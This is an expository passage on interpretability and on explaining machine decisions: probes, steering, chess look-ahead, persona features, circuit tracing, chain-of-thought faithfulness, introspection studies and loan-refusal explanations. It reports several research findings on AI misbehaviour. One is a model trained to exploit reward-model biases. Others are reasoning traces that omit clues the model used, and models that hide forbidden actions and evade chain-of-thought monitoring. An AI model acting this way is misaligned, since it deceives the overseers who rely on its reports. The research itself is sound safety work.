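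Here w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its matching weight, b is a constant added to that sum, and σ turns the total into a probability p. If h is (2, 1), w is (1.5, −1) and b is −1, the total is 1 and p is about 0.73. Fitting the probe changes only w and b, not the network.

If a probe can accurately read some information from a network's activity, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, we can estimate a car's speed from the noise of its tyres, but making the tyres quieter wouldn't slow the car down.

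A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activity into features without a list of properties to start from. It learns to rewrite h as a sum,

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where c is a constant list of numbers, each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training penalises both the error in the sum and the amount of feature activity, so only a few features are active for any input. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

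To find out whether the network uses a feature, they have to intervene. Steering adds a direction v to the activity while the network is running:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever v represents, and a negative α suppresses it. Anthropic's researchers used this method to make a model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. If v is a probe's own w, steering will always raise the probe's reading, so the evidence has to come from what the network does afterwards. A large enough push in any direction can also disrupt a network, so careful researchers compare v with random directions of the same size and check that the output still makes sense.

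### A chess network that looks ahead

Deep Blue looked ahead because its programmers wrote a search algorithm. Leela Chess Zero also has a handwritten search, but its neural network can choose a move without it, and nobody programmed that network to consider future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the network learned to look ahead or only to recognise promising kinds of position.

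The network has 109 million weights in 15 layers and keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on the square h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should already affect its choice of the first move.

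They tested this using activation patching. They altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network's choice changed a lot but the weaker version's hardly changed. Then they ran the network on the original position, replacing its activity for one square with the activity from the altered position. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the right move. Replacing the activity for the square where the player's following move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect of 0.55.

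Researchers also found a component of the network that carries information from the square of a later move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe that combined the activity of two squares predicted where the later move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't working out the move by itself.

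Jenner and colleagues examined only difficult positions and a single line of play in each, and they couldn't describe the whole procedure. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network looks ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though probes read the seventh move poorly. Where two lines of play were possible, corrupting the network's activity at the squares that mattered for one often made it choose the other. Cruz's probes could also read the opponent's replies from the activity, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect. The activity therefore contains information about the replies, but nobody has shown whether or how the network uses it.

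An opponent who says that the network "sees" a checkmate coming is relying on what Dennett called a loan of intelligence, because the explanation assumes intelligence that still has to be explained. These studies explain part of that seeing in terms of components that only move information between squares. They also assign functions to parts that nobody designed, which is the kind of knowledge the design stance needs.

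That knowledge can still lead to a wrong prediction. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) sent the activity of each layer of the same network straight to its output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead components worked normally in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

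Someone who knows about the look-ahead components and assumes they work will wrongly predict that the network plays the winning move. Someone who takes the intentional stance will make the same mistake, since the network appears to have the goal and the information it needs. It is more useful to know that the network is too cautious. About 87% of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead.

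Sandmann and colleagues tested this description by steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then found the winning move in 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The researchers think caution usually helped in the positions the network learned from and carried over to positions where it doesn't help. They found a direction in the network's activity that controls this caution, but couldn't explain how the network produces it.

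### Traits inside language models

OpenAI researchers looked for something similar behind emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on a set of test questions rose most after the fine-tuning, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

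The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they examined.

Several of the other features related to sarcasm, which few people would have guessed from the idea of an evil character. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. TheSUMMARY "the model has become evil" therefore covers several changes that the researchers could partly separate.

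The feature also gave an early warning. Its activity had already risen substantially when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, but the models gave misaligned answers to the test questions only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But the team knew which feature to watch because it had already studied badly misaligned models. When it ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An investigator who didn't know what was wrong would have had a manageable list to read, but no known misbehaviour to test each feature against.

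In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four models whose weights are public. Steering single features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of answers and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the sources of these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the theory that models learn characters in pretraining and that later training selects among them. Showing that such stories create the features would require training a model without the stories.

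Researchers working with Anthropic took a more direct route in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and subtracts the average activity:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

The result is called a persona vector. Developers can use it to monitor a trait by measuring how far activity moves along v, or to suppress the trait by steering with a negative α. Chen and colleagues found that the size of a change in a model's character after fine-tuning correlated strongly with the shift in activity along the matching vector.

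All this is evidence that a persona is involved in emergent misalignment, though a direction that makes many kinds of bad answer more likely needn't amount to a unified character. The explanation is also incomplete, because we learn that something in the network plays the role of a trait, but not how it leads the network to recommend a bank robbery. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to trace the connections between features to find out.

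### Tracing an answer step by step

Anthropic's method for inspecting a network's internals is circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers build a replacement model, in which more interpretable features replace some of the original network's parts, and trace how the features influence one another from input to output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. The replacement is imperfect, so the researchers add terms for the difference between it and the original on each prompt. They can't interpret those terms, but they can see how much of the calculation their account leaves out. They then test the account by intervening in the original model.

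The model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The tracing showed both a path from Dallas features through Texas features to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

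They also asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, which ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". In 25 poems, they activated a feature for a word they chose, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. It is fair to call this planning, because the network represents a possible ending in advance and that ending affects the words before it. But they found such features in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the method may miss it.

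Another case bears directly on the explanation "it wants to please". The researchers studied a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One of these biases was to score recipes higher if they included chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered chocolate. Features representing these biases were active whenever the model acted as an assistant, and they pushed it slightly towards "chocolate". Ordinary cooking features pushed it more strongly towards the same answer, by paths that bypassed the bias features. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to vegetables. The model therefore had both something like an aim of satisfying its graders and a habit of answering "chocolate". Tracing the paths gave a rough estimate of how much each contributed, which could not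 have been learned by asking the model about soup.

Lindsey and colleagues report that tracing gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method takes as given the network's attention, which moves information between words. Some interventions also had to be unnaturally strong, such as setting the synonym features to six times their usual activity to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym.

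Circuit tracing therefore gives designers only part of what Naur called a theory. It shows what some of a network's parts correspond to, but a designer who can change one answer about Dallas is still far from knowing how to add a new ability.

### When is an internal state a belief?

If the model represents Texas on the way to Austin, we may be tempted to say that it believes Dallas is in Texas. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like:

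- accuracy: it generally matches the truth on subjects the model knows about;
- coherence: if it marks a sentence as true, for example, it marks the sentence's negation as false;
- uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, such as geography and medicine;
- use: it affects what the model does.

No single criterion is enough. A state that tracks how often people repeat a claim would be accurate about most familiar facts but wrong about whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. A state that tracks only whether a sentence contains the word "not" would mark every sentence and its negation as opposites, so it would pass a simple test of coherence. In earlier work, the same two philosophers found that probes trained to recognise true sentences could fail when the sentences were negated. A probe can provide evidence for the first three criteria, but only an intervention can establish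 that the network uses the state.

One objection is that the criteria are too strict, since people hold beliefs that contradict one another, and a child who miscalculates change still has beliefs about money. This is a good reason to treat the criteria as matters of degree. A deeper objection comes from interpretationists. If a belief is a pattern in behaviour, a model could have it without any single state that meets all four criteria, and McCarthy expected useful mental concepts to vanish when examined too closely. Someone who shares Fodor's realism will reply that the search is worthwhile because finding such states would show that the beliefs are more than a convenient way to predict the model. The criteria are useful on either view, because a state that meets them would help developers.

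Chalmers has a larger aim, propositional interpretability, which would explain a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that Dallas is in Texas or wanting the user to be satisfied. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he sets the challenge of building a thought logger that would use the facts about a system's algorithm, and perhaps about its surroundings, to list as many of the system's current attitudes as possible. Ideally, it would also record the mechanism responsible for each one.

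Present tools fall well short of this. An active Texas feature indicates a topic but not a claim about it. Even a tool that found the claim would have to distinguish believing it from doubting it or pretending. When an assistant plays the dishonest car dealer, its activity may clearly represent the false mileage without the assistant believing it. A complete log would also be endless, since anyone who believes that Dallas is in Texas presumably also believes that it isn't in Spain, Peru or Japan. Somebody would have to choose which attitudes to list, and that choice may depend on what the log is for.

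A modest version could still help explain why the assistant agreed about the Great Wall. Sandmann and colleagues cite work on language models in which a correct answer can be read from the middle layers, but a tendency to agree with the user overrides it later. That answer may be only one candidate, since the middle layers of the chess network also favour many losing moves before the network settles on a good one. The finding therefore doesn't by itself show that the model knows better and wants to please. To call the answer the model's belief, researchers would have to show that the same state appears when nobody has offered an opinion, and that it affects other answers.

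### How much will researchers understand?

Two leading interpretability groups have lowered their immediate ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could solve directly, using experiments to measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there used to aim mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad behaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning and investigating why a model misbehaved.

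Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than despair. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the newest can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Investigators therefore need tools for reading concepts from the middle of a network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that more reliably finds the intermediate steps a model uses, though they call the result preliminary.

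Others still hope for a nearly complete account. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* argues that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to choose between explanations that are otherwise hard to tell apart. The soup example supports this.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on studying neurons, the network's own units. A well-known neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that tools such as sparse autoencoders are needed to separate them. Cammarata helped establish that view, but now blames poor tools and fixable faults in the early network's architecture. He thinks that neurons mostly expand to detect related things,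 like one that detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain obscure. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

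Even if these descriptions are right, they cover only what single neurons do. A model of this size has more than a million neurons, and an answer depends on how thousands of them act together. Researchers correctly identified the chess network's look-ahead components, but those components didn't always determine its move. Cammarata's result would make a full account much easier to begin, but most of the work of explaining how the neurons act together would remain.

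For now, these tools are better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a tool detects a quarter of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing in a model, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 10% to about 7.7% (0.075 / 0.975). Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that finding nothing with their method should reassure people only very modestly.

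A positive finding can be far more useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons to examine models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. A developer who relied only on the models' answers to test questions would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but the neurons suggested that most of the methods tested had hidden it instead of removing it.

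## What a model's own account of its reasons is worth

Examining a network's internal activity takes expert work and a copy of the weights, and usually explains only part of an answer. Asking the model is much easier. A user who wonders why an assistant agreed that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon can ask it and get a fluent reply within seconds. Designers can do the same when they can't explain a decision themselves.

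A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and reads it while producing the answer, so the written steps can be among the answer's causes. An explanation that a user asks for afterwards can't have caused the answer. The model produces it in a new calculation, which may or may not draw on what happened during the earlier one.

Either kind of account is a faithful explanation if it names the factors that produced the output. For a chain of thought, the answer must depend on the written steps, and the text must not omit any other factor that affected it. For an explanation given afterwards, the model needs information about how it reached the answer and must use that information. A good justification isn't enough, since excellent reasons for an answer may have played no part in producing it.

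### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists had asked the same question about people long before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly whether it might have affected their choice.

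Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own choices often judge what would be a plausible cause rather than observe what went on in their minds. They can still be right, because the real cause is often plausible. A shopper who rejects torn stockings will say she did so because they were torn, but a stranger could have guessed the same reason.

We can therefore test for special access by comparing a person's account with an observer's guesses. Nisbett and a colleague varied several facts in a job applicant's file, such as whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Students read the file, judged her, and reported how much each fact had influenced them. On most judgements, their reports matched outsiders' guesses better than the real effects. Critics objected that the statistical tests were unsuitable, and a reanalysis of the same data found clear evidence that the students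 had some access to what had influenced them.

Other critics questioned whether the shoppers had made a mistake. Suppose a shopper looked at the stockings from left to right and, whenever she saw no difference, slightly favoured the pair she had looked at most recently. Position then affected her choice only by making the last pair seem better. If she said that she chose it for its quality, she correctly gave the immediate cause but missed a more distant one. Whether an explanation is faithful can therefore depend on which cause we asked about.

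### Adding 36 and 59

Using circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers and how it explained its method. The model correctly answered 36 + 59 without writing any steps. Two routes through the network worked in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other determined from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit had to be 5. Together these gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

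When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the one, and add the tens. Anthropic suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it during training. If so, the model's account resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, because it gave the usual explanation for such an answer, which an observer could have given without seeing the model.

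The model's account correctly justifies the answer 95, and anyone who relies on it will predict most of the model's answers correctly. But it may mislead them about the model's errors. Someone who forgets to carry the one will get 85, never 105, whereas a method that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could presumably give an answer that is too low or too high.

The same words could be a faithful explanation if the model wrote them before its answer. If it writes out the schoolbook steps and then takes the digits of its answer from them, it really has carried the one. Researchers would still have to check that the answer depends on the written steps, because the two internal routes might produce 95 anyway.

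### Clues that go unmentioned

A direct way to check a chain of thought is to change something that affects the answer and see whether the text mentions it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that Turpin and others did this in 2023 and found that models could justify answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). Models then tended to choose (A) for the next question and gave other reasons for it.

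Researchers at Anthropic tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a clue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the option the clue suggested, they counted it as having used the clue, with a correction for answers that change at random. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the clue were longer on average than those that included it.

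These clues were simple enough to use without writing out any reasoning, so the rates may not apply to harder problems. A model that has to write out twenty steps to solve a problem can't easily leave them all out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly argued in 2025 that chains of thought may be highly informative even when they are not completely faithful.

Planted clues are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead examined ordinary questions, including pairs in which yes cannot be the right answer to both. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one film came out before another, and yes again when the films are swapped. If it supports each answer with a different line of argument, its arguments probably didn't determine the answers. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests than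 other models, but were still not entirely faithful.

Researchers can also alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it. In 2023, Lanham and others found that models could reach the correct answer despite such changes, which suggests that the answer didn't always depend on the text. But a model may instead have noticed the inserted mistake and corrected it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work before testing open models, notes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model is in general.

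### Can a model notice its own internal states?

A model's later explanation of its reasons would be worth more if models could observe their own internal activity. Whether they can is hard to determine by talking to them, because they are trained on many human descriptions of introspection and can imitate them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by putting a known state into the network and then asking the model about it.

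He found a direction for a concept such as "bread" by subtraction, much as researchers find a persona vector. He told the model that a researcher might insert a "thought" into its activity. He then added the direction to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed a thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the thought from what it had already written about bread.

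With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected concept in about 20% of trials. Some failures were obvious. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied noticing any thought and added that the ocean remained calm. But none of the publicly released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, and injecting concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

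Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking for reasons. He wrote the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account therefore depended on its earlier activity as well as on the text, as a faithful explanation given afterwards must. The experiment also shows that such an account can be wrong, since the model had never chosen the word.

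Other researchers soon repeated the main experiment on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two very large models with 821 concepts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026) used models that process images and text, and required the model to name the concept without claiming to have seen it.

| Source | Model | Noticed and correctly named the concept, best setting | False alarms |
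|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 13.9% | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 12.9% | 0 in 50 |
| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Gemma-3-27B | 34.7% | 0.3% of 972 |

We can't rank the models by these figures, because the concepts, prompts and scoring differed between them. The success rates come from the most favourable settings. The false-alarm rates are less certain than they look, since no false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

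### Noticing without knowing what

Models detect an injected thought much more often than they can name it. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 53.9% of coherent trials. When it named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the model detects a disturbance but not its content, and then fills in something ordinary. They compared this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may know that something affected them and then supply a likely cause.

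*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides supporting evidence from inside Gemma-3-27B. Some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress features that would otherwise lead the model to answer no. The model names the concept using largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

There is also some evidence that models detect content. In the November experiment, Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when the researchers just injected the concept and let it influence the answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and measured how much its answers revealed about which one. With a favourable prompt, the answers carried 1.05 bits of information, about a third of the 3.2 bits (log₂ 9) needed to identify the concept every time.

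Even when a model notices an injected thought, it may only be detecting that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought.

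The smallest models may not even detect a concept injected into their internal activity. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injecting a concept into an 8-billion-weight Llama model made it more likely to answer "yes" whatever the question. To avoid this problem, researchers can ask the model where the injection occurred instead of whether there was one.

In November, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested whether the open model OLMo 3 32B could report a disturbance to its own activity. They disturbed its activity during one of nine numbered sentences and asked it which one. It was right 89.6% of the time when they disturbed the earliest layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they disturbed a later one, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The disturbance left a trace so easy to read that a simple probe could find the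 sentence 98.3% of the time early in pretraining, when the model itself was still at chance. The probe also did better than chance on a network with random weights. A model that can report such an obvious trace may still be unable to report how it added 36 and 59.

Training also affects what models report. At one setting, Gemma-3-27B detected 10.8% of the concepts that researchers injected into its activity. The researchers suspected that training teaches models to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in that activity that leads the model to refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% by giving their model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. A model's denial that anything influenced it is therefore weak evidence that nothing did, because the denial may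 be a habit.

### Knowing one's reasons without observing them

Someone can know how she makes decisions without observing herself as she makes them. A doctor may know that she gives a patient's age more importance than his body weight because she has learned this about herself over the years. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Plunkett and others trained models to make choices based on several features, each with a randomly set weight. The models could then report these weights accurately, and the researchers had ruled out that they were simply inferring them from the input.

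Plunkett's group accepted that the models might have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing the decision as it happened. Stored knowledge would be just as useful for learning which factors usually matter, but less useful if the model decided a particular case in an unusual way, perhaps because of a stray remark in the prompt.

These results fit the earlier finding that models trained to take risks describe themselves as bold. In both experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. But when a user asks an assistant why it agreed with her about the Great Wall, nobody has an independent record to check its explanation against.

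### When an incomplete account is still useful

A chain of thought can leave out an important influence and still help people predict what a model will do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, acknowledges that people who read chains of thought will miss some misbehaviour, but recommends reading them alongside other safety methods. If a chain of thought includes a plan to delete a file, the reader has good reason to expect the deletion, even if the text doesn't explain what led to the plan.

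A reader learns more from a chain of thought when it mentions the factor she cares about. Suppose that a clue determines 120 of a model's 400 answers, and that the chain of thought mentions the clue only in 30 of those cases. When the reader sees a mention, she can predict that the answer would change without the clue. But among the 370 chains of thought that don't mention it, 90 answers still depended on the clue. That is 24%, not much less than the 30% she would have assumed without reading anything.

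Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that as pretraining improves, models get better at reasoning without writing it down. The company expects chains of thought to reveal less as models become more intelligent. It acknowledges that both of its measures are indirect, but the two organisations reached similar conclusions from different evidence.

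Developers may be able to slow this trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information,

I(text; output) = H(output) − H(output | text)

where H(output) is the uncertainty about the output beforehand and H(output | text) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the text. The training made it easier to predict unsafe responses from the chain of thought.

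A text can score well on this measure without explaining anything. A chain of thought consisting only of "I will choose C" would remove all uncertainty about the answer but give no reason for it. Bakker and Anwar also found that the text became more relevant to the final answer. This is closer to what a faithful explanation requires, but it doesn't show that the text includes every factor that mattered.

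An account that predicts the model's behavior well may be enough for people who want to prevent harm. Someone who wants to know whether a particular fact counted against her needs an account that would mention that fact if it did. She can treat the model's explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the fact and asking again.

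## What a duty to explain machine decisions can require

According to step 5 of the argument, someone refused a loan can't demand transparency that depends on an understanding nobody has. But she may not need anyone to understand the lender's system completely to learn why she was refused, because people can explain a refusal in several ways, some of which require very little knowledge of how the system works.

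A bank scores its applicants on four facts. Income and debts are in thousands of euros, and missed payments are those of the past two years:

score = 2 × income − 2 × debts + 5 × years in job − 10 × missed payments

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. Ana earns 30,000 euros a year, owes 10,000, has been in her job for two years and has missed one payment. Her score is 60 − 20 + 10 − 10 = 40, so the bank refuses her.

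### Four explanations of one refusal

The bank could give Ana the full computation. The formula is short, so she can check the arithmetic and every fact in it. If the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, she can have the record corrected, which raises her score to 50 and gets her the loan. If the bank instead used a network with a million weights, the full computation would run to millions of operations. The bank could still print it without understanding it, since that takes only a copy of the system, but Ana could do nothing with it.

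The bank could instead tell Ana which factors weighed most. A typical applicant earns 36,000 euros, owes 6,000, has been in the same job for five years, has missed no payments and scores 85. Ana scores 45 points less. She loses 15 points for her shorter time in the job, 12 for her income, 10 for the missed payment and 8 for her debts, so her time in the job counted most. But the typical applicant under 30 earns 31,000, owes 4,000, has one year in the job, has missed no payments and scores 59. Compared with that applicant, Ana loses 12 points for her debts, 10 for the missed payment and 2 for her income, and gains 5 for her time in the job, so her debts counted most. Both lists are correct, so the bank has to say whom it is comparing her with. Either list may help her notice a fact that is wrong or that shouldn't have counted. To produce such a list for a network, the bank needs a reliable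 way of dividing the score among the facts.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to differ. Sandra Wachter and two colleagues recommended such explanations in 2017 because they don't require anyone to examine the system's internal workings. If a bank refused Ana a loan, for example, it might tell her that she would have got it if she had earned 35,000 euros, had debts of 5,000, been in her job for four years, or missed no payments. The bank can find these statements by running its system again with changed numbers, even if no designer understands the system. Ana can use them to contest a fact or make a plan.

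Counterfactuals can be bad advice, though. If Ana moves to a new employer who pays her 35,000 euros, her time in the job falls to zero and her score is 70 − 20 + 0 − 10 = 40, the same as before. The counterfactual changed only her income, much as McCarthy's ski instructors imagined a pupil who differed only in bending his knees. It was true of the bank's decision but didn't account for how people come to earn more.

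Ana may accept all this and ask why the bank uses such a rule at all. The bank would then have to justify the rule and describe how it tested it. Perhaps it used to lend to anyone who scored at least 40. Of 2,000 borrowers who scored between 40 and 49, 240 failed to repay, compared with 80 of the 2,000 who scored between 50 and 59. If the bank earns 500 euros on a loan that is repaid and loses 5,000 on one that isn't, its average result per loan is

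scores of 40 to 49: 0.88 × 500 − 0.12 × 5,000 = −160 euros

scores of 50 to 59: 0.96 × 500 − 0.04 × 5,000 = +280 euros

Ana learns that the bank loses money on lending to borrowers with scores like hers, even though 88% of them repaid their loans, so it hasn't found that she herself is unreliable. She can now challenge the rule as well as her own score. For example, counting years in the job may disadvantage people who stopped work to care for a child, and she can ask whether the bank's predictions would be any worse if it left that factor out.

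Only this last explanation needs people who understand what they designed, and they don't need to understand all of it. Someone has to know why the bank chose these facts, this threshold and this test. Naur thought documents alone could not preserve a designer's knowledge, and these reasons are part of that knowledge. The designers of a network can know all of them without being able to explain why any single weight has the value it does.

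### Explanations that mislead

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a popular method for dividing a network's score among the facts. It starts from a comparison applicant and replaces that applicant's facts with Ana's, one at a time, recording how much the score moves at each step. The movement can depend on the order of the replacements, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

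contribution of a fact = average of (score after replacing it − score before)

In practice, SHAP also averages over many comparison applicants. With the bank's formula, the order in which it replaces the values makes no difference. But a network might deduct 20 points from anyone who owes more than 8,000 euros or has missed a payment, and still only 20 if both are true, as they are for Ana. If SHAP replaces the debts first, it attributes all 20 points to them and none to the missed payment. If it replaces the missed payment first, it attributes all 20 to that and none to the debts. On average, it attributes 10 points to each.

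If Ana is 10 points short, she will conclude from this list that paying off her debts would get her the loan. Paying them off wouldn't change her score, because the missed payment alone would still lower it by 20 points. SHAP identified the right facts, and its contributions added up correctly, but she couldn't tell from them what would happen if she changed one of those facts.

SHAP has another weakness that dishonest lenders can exploit. It mixes facts from different people, which may create applicants who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with fifteen years in the same job. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that could recognise these artificial applicants. The models discriminated by race or sex when judging real people but used a harmless fact to judge the artificial ones, and SHAP's explanations often named the harmless fact. An inspector who relied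 on SHAP alone could have approved the discriminatory models.

A bank could also have a language model write Ana a letter explaining the refusal. But models' accounts of their own decisions can leave out what mattered, so the letter might be wrong without her or the bank noticing.

### Using only models that people can follow

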